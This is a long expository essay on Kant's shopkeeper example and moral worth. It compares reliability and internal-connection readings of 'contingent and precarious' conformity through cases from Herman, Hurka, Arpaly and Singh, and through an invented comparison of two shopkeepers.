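# Kant's Shopkeeper and Whether Moral Praise Requires a Reliable Route to Right Action

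## What does Kant say about the shopkeeper?

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honest dealing is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant holds that his action lacks *moral worth*, meaning that he deserves no moral credit for it. Most readers accept this verdict but disagree about the reason for it. The case is a standard example in moral philosophy, and philosophers still use it to test theories of how a motive must be related to a right action for the agent to deserve credit.

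The example takes up a few lines at 4:397, which means page 397 in volume 4 of the standard German edition; most translations print these numbers in the margin. Duty forbids a merchant to overcharge an inexperienced customer, someone who does not know the going price and would not notice if the merchant added to it. Where trade is busy, Kant goes on, the prudent merchant does not overcharge anyway. He sets one fixed price for all comers, and even a child "buys just as cheaply from him as anyone else". That is honest service, but it gives us too little reason to believe that the merchant acted from duty and from principles of honesty, since "his advantage required it". Nor should we imagine that he loves his customers too much to favour one over another. Kant concludes that the merchant acted merely from a self-serving aim. (There may even be two tradesmen in the passage. Orr's literal translation,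 *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, has a "shopkeeper" who must not overcharge and a "shrewd merchant" who keeps the fixed price. Later writers treat them as one man.)

Kant does not explain why the fixed price is profitable, beyond the remark about busy trade, and his readers have explained it differently. Christine Korsgaard, in her introduction to *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1998), describes the merchant as protecting his reputation. In Jonathan Bennett's paraphrase, *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals*, the merchant faces a buyers' market and would lose business by charging children more. On both readings, he values the fair price only as a means to something else.

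### The good will, duty and inclination

The first section of the *Groundwork* starts from ordinary moral judgement and works back to the principle behind it. It opens with the claim that nothing is good without limitation except a *good will* (4:393). Courage, intelligence, wealth and health are worth having, but a bad person can misuse them. A villain's cool head makes him more dangerous and more abominable. A good will keeps its full value even when bad luck stops it from achieving anything.

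Kant never quite defines the good will. Allen Wood, in *The Good Will*, reconstructs it from Kant's other remarks as a will that adopts the right maxims. A *maxim* is the principle on which a person acts, which Kant calls the "subjective principle of the volition" (note to 4:400). Keith Simmons, in *Kant on Moral Worth* (1989), offers two maxims that a shopkeeper might have. One is to be honest in all dealings with others, and the other is to give the right change in competitive circumstances. On a busy market day, an observer couldn't tell which maxim the shopkeeper had adopted, because both lead to giving the right change.

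*Duty* is what morality requires of a person, regardless of what that person wants. Kant defines it as "the necessity of an action from respect for the law" (4:400), where the law is the moral law and respect is the recognition that it binds one's own will. An *inclination* is a desire or feeling that moves someone to act. Both love of gain and sympathy are inclinations. J. David Velleman, in *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, remarks that we would simply say "desires".

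Kant turns from the good will to duty because duty shows a good will at work against obstacles, which he thinks make it easier to see. He wants to find the principle that moves a person who does right only because it is right, and he expects this to be the principle of morality itself. He states it a few pages later: act only in such a way that you could also will your maxim to become a universal law (4:402). The shopkeeper example is an early step in this derivation, and Kant did not intend it as a complete theory of praise.

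### How Kant sorts actions

At 4:397 Kant sorts actions by whether they agree with duty and by what moves the agent. He sets aside actions contrary to duty, such as a shopkeeper cheating a child, because nobody could do them from duty.

Other actions are *in conformity with duty*, meaning that the agent does what duty requires, whatever the motive. The agent may have no wish to do the action itself and do it only for a further purpose, as the merchant charges everyone the same price for the sake of trade. Or the agent may have an *immediate inclination* to the action, wanting to do it for its own sake, as a merchant would if he charged everyone alike out of affection. Kant raises this possibility and dismisses it. Finally, an agent may act *from duty*, doing what duty requires because duty requires it.

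Callanan (2013), in the student guide *Kant's Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, gives an example of a shopkeeper who acts from duty, which Kant does not. Joe and Angela run shops, and both have considered charging children and tourists more. Angela reasons that she would be ruined if word got out, so she keeps one price. Joe reasons that he might well make more money by varying his prices but that it would be unfair, so he keeps one price too. On Kant's view, only Joe acts from duty.

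Kant says it is easy to tell duty from self-interest when the agent has no immediate inclination to the action, and much harder when the agent has one. Readers have disagreed about which kind of case the merchant is. Bennett counts him among the harder cases, because the example comes directly after Kant's remark about them and is introduced with "e.g." Korsgaard holds that Kant mentions the example "only to lay it aside". She seems to be right, since Kant explicitly says that we should not credit the merchant with an immediate inclination toward his customers, which makes his an easy case. Hardly anyone would mistake a wish for steady trade for a moral motive, though they might mistake kindness for one.

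### The sympathetic helper

Kant writes at 4:398 that helping others where one can is a duty, and that some people are so "sympathetically attuned" that they delight in spreading joy, with no thought of vanity or gain. He asserts that their helpful actions, however dutiful and amiable, have "no true moral worth".

To show what is missing, Kant changes one thing about the man. Suppose this friend of humanity is so clouded by his own grief that he loses his sympathy for others. He can still help people in distress, but their distress no longer moves him. If he now "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps solely from duty, Kant says, only then does his action have authentic moral worth. Kant adds a second man, who is by nature cold and indifferent to others' suffering, perhaps because he bears his own so patiently. This man can still find in himself the source of a far higher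 worth than a good-natured temperament could give him.

The cheerful helper is much closer than the merchant to the man who helps from duty. As Korsgaard reads the passage, he has no ulterior purpose and wants to help, just as the dutiful man does, but their reasons for adopting that purpose differ. The cheerful man chooses to help because he enjoys it, and he chooses his ends according to his desires. The dutiful man thinks that other people's needs oblige him to help. Korsgaard therefore assigns them different maxims. Wood thinks a person can adopt the same maxim, to help people in need, out of sympathy or out of duty, and that acting from duty means having to constrain oneself to follow it. Kant's wording is a difficulty for Wood's reading. Kant says that the cheerful man's "maxim lacks moral content", and then locates the moral worth of an action in its maxim (4:399). If the two men's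 actions differ in worth, it is hard to see how their maxims could be the same.

The passage has drawn criticism. Simmons quotes a joke by the poet Friedrich Schiller in which a man who serves his friends gladly worries that he is therefore not virtuous, and is advised to learn to despise them. Korsgaard calls the idea behind the joke a common misreading. Kant removes the helper's sympathy to show the motive of duty working alone, and he does not say that sympathy spoils an action. Marcia Baron, in *Acting from Duty*, likewise argues that one can act from duty while also being inclined to the action and enjoying it, though how to give credit when both motives are at work is a separate problem. Wood concedes more to the critics. He admits that many readers do not feel the special esteem Kant expected them to feel for the man who struggles.

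Readers generally agree with Kant about the merchant but not about the helper. We might withhold credit from the merchant because he is selfish, because he cares about fair prices only as a means, or because his honesty may last only as long as the market conditions behind it. We can't tell from the example which of these reasons matters. The helper is neither selfish nor using anyone as a means to profit, but Kant still denies that his help has moral worth. Kant's reason must therefore apply to both men.

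### Esteem and praise

Kant denies esteem to sympathy but still allows it some praise. He says sympathy is "on the same footing as other inclinations", such as the inclination to honour. When the inclination to honour "fortunately encounters" something that serves the common good and agrees with duty, it "deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem" (4:398). Strictly, Kant is praising the love of honour here, and the praise extends to sympathy by comparison. He does not say whether the merchant's love of gain deserves any praise.

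Velleman takes praise and esteem to be different kinds of appreciation. Praise involves comparing and ranking, whereas esteem involves valuing something as special, the way parents value each of their children without placing one above another. He bases this on Kant's remark that the worth of character is the highest "without any comparison" (4:399). The reading is attractive, but Kant himself does not explain the difference.

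The philosophical use of "praise" has shifted since 1785. When philosophers today call a right action "praiseworthy", they usually mean that the agent deserves moral credit for it, which corresponds to Kant's *esteem*. His "praise and encouragement" is weaker. A town could consistently be glad of the merchant's fixed prices, say so, and urge him to keep them, while denying that he is praiseworthy in the modern sense.

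### Right action, moral worth and virtue

It helps to ask separately whether the shopkeeper acted rightly, whether he deserves credit for it, and whether he is a good person. Richard McCarty, in *Duty and Moral Worth* (2015), attributes much of the dispute over Kant to a failure to distinguish such evaluations.

The merchant did act rightly. The child paid a fair price, and the merchant's reasons do not change that.

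Kant denies that the shopkeeper's action has moral worth, so the shopkeeper deserves no moral credit for it. Many philosophers explain this by a *non-accidentality condition*, on which an action has moral worth only if it is no accident, given the agent's motives, that the action is right. The shopkeeper wanted profit, and in a busy market the profitable price happened to be the fair one. Kant's word "fortunately" suggests this idea, as does his remark in the preface that right conduct from other motives is only "contingent and precarious" (4:390). But "accident" could mean that the shopkeeper's motive would lead him to act wrongly in other circumstances. It could also mean that his motive has nothing to do with what makes the fair price right, even if it reliably leads him to charge that price.

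The last question is about *virtue*, meaning the goodness of a person's lasting character rather than the moral worth of one action. (Wood explains that Kant uses the word more narrowly, for strength in carrying out good maxims, so a person may have a good will and still be too weak to act on it.) We can learn little about a person's whole character from one pricing policy. The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Do Your Duty* presents the merchant's action as one that does not express a good will, but Wood thinks Kant meant the example to show neither a good will nor the lack of one. Kant's description leaves open the possibility that the merchant would have been honest from duty if honesty had not paid. Simmons finds a harsher judgement in Kant's later book on religion, where a man who obeys the moral law only to the letter, from some other motive, "despite all his good deeds, is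 nevertheless evil". That fits a merchant who would put profit before honesty whenever they conflicted, but Kant does not say at 4:397 whether this merchant would.

### Can anyone know the motive?

Kant stipulates the shopkeeper's motive, but he doubted that anyone could establish a person's motive in real life. He writes at 4:407 that it is "absolutely impossible" to settle by experience with complete certainty whether even one dutiful action has ever rested on moral grounds alone. Moral worth depends on inner principles "which one does not see". A man may examine himself as hard as he can, find nothing except duty that could have moved him to a great sacrifice, and still be wrong, because the real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love.

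This is a limit on what we can know about motives. It does not change Kant's account of moral worth, since an action can have moral worth even if no one can confirm it. But it does limit how the examples can be used. Korsgaard points out that Kant asks us to take the motives in them as given and judge the actions accordingly, so the examples are not evidence about how people behave. His argument does not require that anyone has ever acted from duty. He makes a similar point about friendship at 4:408, where he writes that reason demands pure honesty of every friend even if there has never yet been an honest one.

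## Why does Kant call right action from other motives precarious?

In the preface to the *Groundwork*, before the shopkeeper appears, Kant gives a general reason for denying moral worth to men like him. At 4:390 he explains why moral philosophy must look for principles that do not come from experience. As long as people lack a "supreme norm" for judging correctly, he writes, morals remain open to all sorts of corruption. He adds that a morally good action must conform to the moral law and also be done for its sake. Otherwise its conformity is "only very contingent and precarious", because a ground (whatever moves the agent to act) that is not moral, such as love of gain or sympathy, will now and then produce lawful actions but will often produce unlawful ones.

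Translations of Kant differ on how often non-moral motives lead to unlawful actions. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, quotes a version with "often", and Simmons quotes one with "very often". Wood's version has "more often", which means that these motives produce more unlawful actions than lawful ones.

### The argument in the preface

With its unstated steps filled in, Kant's argument runs as follows.

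1. An action is morally good only if its conformity with the moral law is more than contingent and precarious.
2. A non-moral ground sometimes produces lawful actions but often produces unlawful ones.
3. So when an action from a non-moral ground is lawful, its conformity with the law is only contingent and precarious.
4. So no action from a non-moral ground is morally good.
5. Any action not done for the sake of the law comes from a non-moral ground.
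6. So an action is morally good only if the agent does it for the sake of the law.

Kant states the second, third and sixth steps and leaves the others to the reader. The first premise is an early version of the non-accidentality condition. The conclusion is that acting for the sake of the law is necessary for moral goodness, not that it is sufficient. To establish sufficiency, Kant would also have to show that the motive of duty lacks the defect he finds in other motives, and he does not argue for this at 4:390.

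Scholars disagree about the move from the second step to the third. Kant might mean that conformity is precarious simply because the motive often leads to wrong action, or that the wrong actions reveal some other defect in the motive, which is there even when the action is right. Satne (2013), in *Reliability of motivation and the moral value of actions*, calls these the "reliability" and "internal connection" interpretations.

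### Precarious because unreliable

On the reliability interpretation, a motive that leads to right action unreliably does so by accident. Satne counts a motive as reliable if it makes doing one's duty more probable than not, and she finds this interpretation in the work of the Kant scholars Paul Guyer and Richard Henson. It takes Kant's sentence at face value, since he calls the conformity precarious because non-moral grounds have a bad record of producing right action. It also fits the shopkeeper easily. Simmons points out that the shopkeeper may start to treat customers unfairly once she has cornered the market. Her motive would be the same, but it would now lead her to cheat.

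Other passages in Kant also support this interpretation. Weber (2003), in *The Motive of Duty and the Nature of Emotions*, cites a later remark in the *Groundwork* that innocence is splendid but does not "keep very well" and is "easily misled". He also credits Guyer with showing that Kant, in his lectures on ethics, compares the reliability of duty with that of other motives.

The second premise looks false if it is a claim about frequency. A merchant in a competitive town might never cheat anyone in his whole career. Sympathy for people in distress also usually leads to right action, so it would often count as reliable by Satne's definition. Kant offers no evidence that sympathetic people do wrong very often.

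It is also unclear whether duty is more reliable. Satne, following Robert Johnson, distinguishes two ways a motive can be unreliable. Its content may be at fault, as when someone aims to relieve distress and relieving it happens to be wrong. Or the motive may be weak, changeable or absent when the agent needs it, as sympathy was for Kant's grieving helper. Critics of Kant, including Bernard Williams and Lawrence Blum, reply that the sense of duty can also be weak or absent. How steady it is depends on the person and the circumstances, and some people are more reliably kind than conscientious.

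Weber correctly notes that duty need not be foolproof to be more reliable than sympathy. But this would not establish Kant's claim that an action from sympathy has no moral worth. If moral worth depended on how reliable a motive was, an action from sympathy should have only somewhat less of it than an action from duty.

Satne also argues that the reliability interpretation conflicts with Kant's theory of action, because it treats motives as forces, the strongest of which produces the action. In his later book on religion, Kant holds that an incentive can determine the will only if the agent has taken it up into a maxim, a claim Henry Allison named the *Incorporation Thesis*. On this view, a person who helps from sympathy is not pushed into it by the feeling, but treats sympathy as a reason to help and acts on that principle. This is a good objection to anyone who measures reliability by the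 strength of a feeling. But we can ask how often a maxim would lead someone to act wrongly without supposing that it pushes anyone, so the objection doesn't rule out a version of the interpretation that measures reliability this way.

### Precarious because not directed at rightness

On the internal connection interpretation, right action from another motive is accidental because the motive has nothing to do with the action's being right. Satne, who prefers this interpretation, explains it through Kant's complaint that the sympathetic helper's maxim "lacks moral content". On her account, a maxim has moral content only if it presents the action as something duty requires, and the helper's maxim presents it as something he feels inclined to do. Any wrong he does as a result is a symptom of this defect.

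This fits Kant's discussion of the helper better than the reliability interpretation does. Kant never suggests that the man's kindness has led him to do wrong or is about to. He looks only at the maxim, which is where he locates moral worth. Velleman likewise explains moral worth by the principle that determines the action. He imagines a shopkeeper who wants nothing except easy gain but still gives the right change. None of the shopkeeper's desires could have been his reason, so he must have acted on a principle of not acting without a good enough reason. This explanation does not depend on how often he gives the right change. Kahn's explanation in *The Motive of Duty and Kantian Moral Worth* does not depend on reliability either. He holds that action from duty has special worth because it is an instance of good willing, and a good will is the only unconditional good.

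Satne describes a case that helps separate the two interpretations. Suppose a man's maxim is to help people in need whenever he feels inclined to, as long as he sincerely believes that he is not doing wrong, so he will never knowingly help a criminal. Satne thinks his maxim is permissible but that his help still lacks moral worth, because he would not give it without the inclination. If the only problem with sympathy were that it leads people into wrong actions, this man's proviso would remove most of it. A defender of the reliability interpretation could answer that the proviso can only stop him from helping, so it won't make him help when he ought to but doesn't feel like it. He is therefore still unreliable in one respect, and the case is not decisive.

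Wood applies 4:390 more narrowly. He imagines someone whose policy is to treat other people in whatever way gives him the most pleasure at the moment, so that he is generous on good days and nasty on bad ones. His generosity is precarious in exactly Kant's sense, and even "more often" is believable in his case. But Wood thinks that someone whose sympathy leads her to a general maxim of helping has a good will. This reading makes the second premise much more plausible, but it restricts the premise to people who follow their moods, whereas Kant writes about any ground that is not moral.

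Wood also says that Kant never treats what the merchant or the helper would have done in other circumstances as relevant to whether they act from duty. This is awkward for the reliability interpretation. If a profit motive has so far produced only fair prices, the only reason to call it unreliable is what it would produce if conditions changed.

The main difficulty for the internal connection interpretation is 4:390, where Kant complains about the actions that non-moral grounds *produce*. Some critics infer that a moral motive must produce right action more than "now and then". Barbara Herman, a Kant scholar who defends a version of this interpretation, denies that the motive of duty must be able to prevail in altered circumstances. On her view, a person's action from duty today can have moral worth even if that person would give in to temptation tomorrow. Herman treats the strength to resist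 temptation as a matter of virtue. Allison disagrees, and Satne quotes him as saying that an action whose dutifulness is not contingent "still would have been performed had circumstances been different".

Weber suggests that Kant had both ideas in mind, with "precarious" expressing a worry about reliability and "contingent" a worry about accidental rightness. He is probably right that both worries are present, though the two words may not divide so neatly. The most natural way to combine them is to treat unreliability as Kant's evidence that the rightness is accidental. If a motive is not directed at rightness, we should expect it to lead to wrong action sooner or later. Simmons illustrates the connection by giving the shopkeeper the maxim "I shall always act honestly, except when the profit motive says not to." The exception is part of the principle from the start, so the principle is defective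 even if she never uses the exception. This reading makes sense of Kant's "since" and of his later emphasis on maxims. It leaves open what he would say about a non-moral motive that never led to wrong action, because at 4:390 he assumes that such motives do.

### Herman's art thief

Herman developed the idea of an internal connection in "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981). She begins with reliability. Weber quotes her as writing that "the moral fault with the profit motive is that it is unreliable" and that we need a motive that will guarantee right action. But he adds that she later suggests a reliable motive would not be enough for moral worth.

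Herman's best-known example concerns sympathy. In Isserow's slightly modified version, a passer-by sees an artist struggling to lift her painting outside a museum. He wants to help, so he gives her a hand. This is the right thing to do, but Herman argues that he did right by luck, because he was just as likely to help a struggling art thief.

The passer-by wants to help someone who is struggling, and the artist and the thief are both struggling. His desire therefore gives him the same reason to help either of them, although helping the artist is right and helping the thief is wrong. (Weber allows that it would be right to help a thief whose life or limb was at risk, though we should then call the police.) So when the passer-by helps the artist, he isn't moved by the rightness of helping, and he does the right thing because the person he happened to meet was an artist.

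Herman argues that someone who acts from duty cares whether her action is right. She helps the artist because she thinks she ought to, so if she realised that the painting was stolen, her motive would give her a reason to stop. When she does the right thing, she does it because she cares about doing right.

If the argument works, the same reason applies to both of Kant's examples. The merchant wants profit and the helper wants to relieve distress. Although one desire is selfish and the other is kind, neither is a desire to do what is right.

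Isserow objects that few people's helpfulness is as indiscriminate as Herman supposes. She would gladly help a friend set up a new computer, but it doesn't follow that she would gladly help that friend set off a nuclear bomb. Likewise, a man's helping an artist doesn't show that he would probably help a thief. Isserow therefore takes the worry to be that the man's desire to help gives us no assurance that he would refuse to help the thief.

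This restatement saves the argument but also changes it. Herman originally claimed that the passer-by was *just as likely* to help a thief, which is false of most people. The restated claim is only that he might help one. That is much easier to accept, but it sets a higher standard, since the motive must now rule out wrong action altogether.

Herman could reply that her example concerns someone whose only motive is a desire to help, as Satne's account of her argument makes explicit. Most of us would hesitate over the thief because we have other motives as well. If we hesitate because we think it would be wrong to help him, then a concern for morality is already affecting what we do, and the example isn't about sympathy alone. But Weber suggests that "proper" sympathy might not extend to the thief in the first place. He compares it to proper parental love, which would be concerned with a child's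 ultimate interest in learning to fend for herself. If sympathy can be educated in this way, it may extend only to people we ought to help, without any thought about duty. It would then be harder to maintain that sympathy leads to right action only by accident.

Not everyone's sympathy is like that. Satne says it is not very uncommon to feel inclined to help someone who doesn't deserve it. Herman's argument therefore seems sound for the bare desire to help but weaker for the more discerning sympathy many people have.

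### Can the motive of duty go wrong too?

Isserow reports an objection that Thomas Hurka makes in *Many Faces of Virtue* (2014), using Herman's own example. He argues that Herman's criticism of sympathy applies equally to the motive of duty if that motive is only a desire to do what is right. Someone might falsely believe that her duty to help others takes priority over any duty to respect property. If she saw the thief struggling with the painting, she would conclude that she was morally required to help him and, acting from duty, would help him steal it.

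On the reliability interpretation, this is a serious problem. How reliably the motive of duty leads to right action depends on the agent's moral beliefs, and a conscientious person with terrible beliefs may do more wrong than a kind person who seldom thinks about morality. Kant could still say that duty is more reliable in people whose moral beliefs are mostly true, but then the advantage would come from their beliefs as much as from their motive.

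A defender of the internal connection interpretation has a better reply, at least at first. The thief's helper wanted to do what was right, but her belief about what was right was mistaken. Since her action was wrong, nobody needs to explain why she deserves credit for acting rightly.

But people with bad moral beliefs sometimes do the right thing. Suppose a shopkeeper sincerely wants to do his duty and thinks his duty is to charge whatever his father charged. His father happened to charge fair prices, so he does too. He acts from duty, and his motive is directed at rightness in the way Herman requires. Yet if his father had cheated children, he would cheat them too, with a clear conscience. His fair prices seem as accidental as those of Kant's merchant. So an interest in rightness is not enough to make right action non-accidental.

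One response separates moral worth from right action. Richard McCarty, in *Duty and Moral Worth*, holds that even a wrong action can have moral worth if the agent thought it was her duty and did it for that reason. On his view, the thief's helper would deserve credit, and Hurka's case would not threaten duty's special status. But this abandons the argument of 4:390 as Herman understands it, because if a wrong action can have moral worth, then moral worth can't consist in its being no accident that the action is right. McCarty's view also departs from what Isserow describes as the traditional view, that only right actions can have moral worth.

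The other response is to require knowledge. Hurka himself suggests that it may be charitable to read Herman as assuming that a Kantian agent "knows and is motivated by her duty". This requirement excludes the thief's helper, because nobody can know that an action is her duty when it isn't. It also excludes the shopkeeper who copies his father, which requiring only a true belief would not do. His belief that he ought to charge this price is true, but it isn't knowledge, because he is right only by luck. Paulina Sliwa later made knowledge part of her account of acting from duty for much the same reason.

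The addition has some basis in Kant. His remark about precarious conformity comes directly after his warning that morals are open to corruption without a norm for judging correctly. He evidently thought that people needed to be able to tell what their duty was, as well as be willing to do it. But he did not say at 4:390 that an action lacks moral worth if the agent judged correctly by luck.

A person knows that an action is right only if she could not easily have been mistaken. By requiring this knowledge, defenders of the internal connection interpretation also require the agent's moral judgement to be reliable, although their interpretation treated unreliability as only a symptom of a badly directed motive.

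Kantians who think that moral worth is within everyone's reach face a problem. Kant's example of the man who is cold by nature suggests that they are right, and Satne reads Kant as holding that the moral incentive is always available to us. But Sverdlik (2001), in *Kant, Nonaccidentalness and the Availability of Moral Worth*, argues that this availability is in tension with the claim that duty makes right action non-accidental, and that Kantians will have to give up one or the other. The tension is easy to see given the knowledge requirement, because someone who grew up among people with false moral beliefs can still try to do her duty but may have no way of knowing what it is.

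## Would a profit motive that always led to fair prices deserve praise?

At 4:390 Kant complains that motives such as love of gain often lead people to act wrongly. Suppose one merchant's love of gain never does. In his town the fair price is always the most profitable, so he charges it to every customer for his whole career, only for the profit. If the only trouble with the profit motive were that it sometimes makes merchants overcharge, he would deserve moral credit for his fair prices. Several philosophers who have considered a motive like his think he would still deserve none. They need to explain how his honesty can be an accident when he sets the price on purpose and never gets it wrong.

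### Three meanings of "accident"

The philosopher Zoë Johnson King observes that "deliberate" and "accidental" are opposites, in a passage that Singh quotes in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality* (2020). The merchant deliberately charges three marks for a bag of coffee, so it is no accident that he charges that amount. The only thing that could be accidental is that three marks is the right price to charge.

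The simplest kind of accident is a result that nobody intended. Isserow imagines that she happens to be standing under a balcony when someone falls from it, and she breaks the fall. She deserves no praise, since she did not set out to save anyone. She then imagines saving the person intentionally, but only because the person owes her money. Her rescue is no longer an accident, but given her motive, it is still an accident that she does what is right. The merchant is like Isserow in the second case, because he charges fair prices intentionally but doesn't care whether doing so is right.

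We also call a result an accident when it could easily have been otherwise. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic because she wants good evaluations. Giving the extensions is right, but on their account she does the right thing by accident, because in a wide range of circumstances the same motive would have led her to do something wrong, such as inflating grades or cancelling classes unnecessarily. Philosophers call this a *modal* explanation, one that appeals to what could or would have happened and not only to what did.

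People can reliably produce results they don't intend. A man who sits under the same balcony all day, every day, for the shade will break the fall of anyone who drops from it, though he never means to. Someone who means to save a drowning swimmer and throws a rope that barely reaches him still deserves credit for the rescue, even though it could easily have failed. Singh reports a similar argument from Johnson King, who holds that a right action can have moral worth even when the agent's success was highly uncertain.

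A right action can be accidental in another way, if what makes it right plays no part in explaining why the agent did it. Isserow imagines diving into dangerous rapids to save her poodle, only to win acclaim. The rescue is right partly because the dog's life has value, but that value has nothing to do with why she jumps. Perhaps she would have stayed on the bank if nobody had been watching, but Isserow thinks this matters only as a sign of her motive. The merchant's fair price is accidental in the same way. Overcharging a child would be wrong because it would take advantage of the child's ignorance, and the merchant gives this no weight when he sets his price.

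Singh shows that an action can be accidentally right even when the motive is good. In Singh's example, Dora goes to a concert because misleading evidence has convinced her that the proceeds will go to charity. She has forgotten that she promised a friend she would go, and that promise is what makes going right. At the concert she learns with dismay that the charity will get nothing, then sees her friend and realises that she has kept her promise by accident. Singh grants that Dora's motive reflects well on her, but Dora still doesn't deserve credit for doing the right thing.

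He compares her to a person in a *Gettier case*, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which someone has good reason for a belief that is true only by luck. For example, a man might glance at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. The man deserves credit for forming his belief about the time sensibly, but not for its being true.

We can't learn from Dora's case which meaning of "accident" matters, because she kept her promise by accident in every sense. She didn't intend to keep it, she could easily have missed the concert, and the promise was not part of why she went. We need a case in which someone reliably does the right thing for a reason unrelated to its being right.

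### A hundred pricing decisions

Here is an example with invented numbers. Otto, a shopkeeper, cares only about profit, so he chooses the most profitable price in each of 100 pricing decisions. In a town with little competition, the fair price is the most profitable one in 60 of the 100 decisions. In a busier town it is the most profitable in 99, and in the busiest town in all 100. Lena, another shopkeeper, thinks it is wrong to take advantage of her customers, but in 40 of her 100 decisions she gives in to temptation and overcharges.

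| Merchant | Fair prices in 100 decisions | Why the merchant charges them |
|---|---|---|
| Otto, little competition | 60 | They pay best |
| Otto, busier town | 99 | They pay best |
| Otto, busiest town | 100 | They pay best |
| Lena | 60 | They are fair |

If moral worth depended only on how reliably a motive leads to right action, Otto would deserve as much credit as Lena in the first town and more than Lena in the other two. Satne defines a reliable motive as one that leads to right action more often than not, and if that were enough for moral worth, Otto would deserve credit in all three. Most of us would give Lena more credit than Otto. When Lena charges a fair price, she does so because it is fair, and she seems to deserve some credit for it. Otto seems to deserve none, even in the town where he never overcharges anyone. Lena is to blame for the other 40 prices, but moral worth belongs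 to single actions, so cheating one customer doesn't cancel the credit for treating another fairly.

Otto also wants the same thing in every town and sets his prices in the same way. His record improves from 60 to 100 only because he has more competitors. It would be strange if he earned moral credit because somebody else opened a shop.

Someone who gives in as often as Lena does can still care about fairness, though weakly, and such weak concern is common. In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly describes a woman called Mary who knows that failing to send back a friend's book will break a promise and cause needless distress. Mary feels guilty but doesn't send it, because it is freezing outside. Arpaly writes that Mary cares about morality, "but not very much". Lena may be the same sort of person. We would probably give her very little credit if she charged fair prices only when they cost her nothing,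 so the example works best if some of her 60 fair prices cost her money.

The more serious reply is that the example counts only against the view that reliability is *all* that matters, which few people hold. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, takes Kant's worry at 4:390 to be about reliability and builds reliability into her own theory. But she also requires the agent to act for the reasons that make the action right. She would deny credit to someone who saves a life only in the hope of appearing in the local paper, and for the same reason she would deny it to Otto in every town. Lena might fail her test too, if Lena's concern for fairness is too easily overcome. So the comparison shows that reliability is not enough for moral worth, but not that it is unnecessary.

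### Can a motive be perfectly reliable and still right by accident?

Singh thinks Kant's phrase "contingent and precarious" is misleading. It suggests that an action is non-accidentally right when its rightness is stable, so that the agent would have done right in other circumstances as well. Singh answers that this can't be what we mean, because even if self-interest led the shopkeeper to do right "with extreme reliability", he would deserve no credit. Some connection must hold between the rightness of an action and the agent's motive if the agent is to deserve credit for acting rightly, and Singh concludes that the connection "is not a modal one". (His own account of it, on which the agent must act on moral reasons because she takes them to be moral reasons, is one of several.)

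His argument takes little more than a sentence and depends on our agreeing with him about the shopkeeper. Arpaly had already argued for the same conclusion at slightly greater length. She asks us to imagine Kant's merchant in a world where "some invisible hand" makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. His fair pricing still seems accidental to her. She suggests that it is accidental in the same way that someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita* for the scandal reads a superior book by accident. A critic has no interest in what draws that reader to the novel, just as a moral philosopher has no interest in what draws the merchant to fair prices. Arpaly concludes that the merchant deserves no credit because he is not responding to moral reasons.

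The comparison with *Lolita* helps because we can imagine the reader choosing good books as reliably as we like. Suppose only great novels satisfy his taste for scandal, so he reads nothing but masterpieces for the rest of his life. His recommendations would be excellent, but we wouldn't credit him with literary taste.

Even Herman, whose early discussion of the profit motive stressed its unreliability, allows for this possibility. Kahn, in *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*, quotes her as saying that nonmoral motives may lead to dutiful actions "with any degree of regularity desired". The problem, Herman says, is that these actions result from a "fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances". As Kahn explains Herman's view, the motive of duty leads only to right actions, and no other motive does. This contrast is harder to draw for Otto in the busiest town,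 where every price he charges is fair. To draw it, Herman would have to include the prices his motive would lead him to charge elsewhere, and she would again be relying on what he would do in other circumstances.

A defender of the modal explanation could use this to resist Singh. Otto's record is perfect, but it depends on a market that could change. If a flood drove his competitors away, he would start overcharging the following week. On this view, he has been lucky for a long time, and we withhold credit because his prices could easily become unfair.

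That is a good answer if all we know about Otto is that he made 100 fair decisions. It is much weaker against Arpaly's version, in which the world guarantees that honesty pays. The defender could say that even this world might have been different. But if possibilities that remote count, hardly any right action would be safe enough to earn credit. Even Lena's fair prices would not be, since she might have grown up among people who taught her that ignorant customers deserve whatever they get.

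Dora's case, if we make her reliable as well, suggests that Otto's selfishness is not why we withhold credit from him. Suppose that her friend only ever asks her to promise to attend charity concerts, that Dora always forgets these promises, and that she goes to every charity concert in town because she wants to help. She is generous and will keep every promise she makes to this friend, but she deserves no credit for keeping her word because she never goes to a concert to keep a promise.

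Singh's position has a weakness. He explains the relevant kind of non-accidentality as whatever connection makes the agent deserve credit for acting rightly. If that is all the word means, calling Otto's honesty accidental only repeats that he deserves no credit, without explaining why. Singh makes a similar complaint about Johnson King's claim that moral worth requires *deliberately* doing the right thing, which he considers a restatement of the non-accidentality condition. Arpaly's diagnosis avoids this problem because she says which connection is missing. Otto's reasons for charging the fair price are not the reasons that make it right. She may not have identified the right connection, but we can test the one she names against other cases.

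### Inspectors and watchful customers

Competition is only one way to make Otto reliable. The town could send inspectors to fine any merchant who overcharges, or parents could check what their children paid and stop using shops that cheat them. Either way, overcharging would be unprofitable, so Otto would charge a fair price in all 100 decisions, even with no competitors.

This would be good for his customers, but it wouldn't earn him any credit. To Otto, an inspector is another fact that affects his profits, like the cost of flour. The same goes for Tal and Tierney's professor. Suppose her university learned to detect inflated grades and needlessly cancelled classes, and punished both so severely that her ambition would never lead her to either. She would then be much less likely to do wrong, so most of Tal and Tierney's explanation of why she acts rightly only by accident when she gives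 extensions would no longer apply. But she would still give extensions for the sake of her evaluations, and she would seem no more praiseworthy than before.

Watchful customers complicate the claim that rightness plays no part in explaining what Otto does. If parents avoid his shop whenever he treats a child unfairly, then fair prices are profitable *because* they are fair, and Otto charges them because they are profitable. He may even work out what a fair price would be, so that he can charge exactly that and keep the parents happy. He would then be charging the fair price deliberately, under that description.

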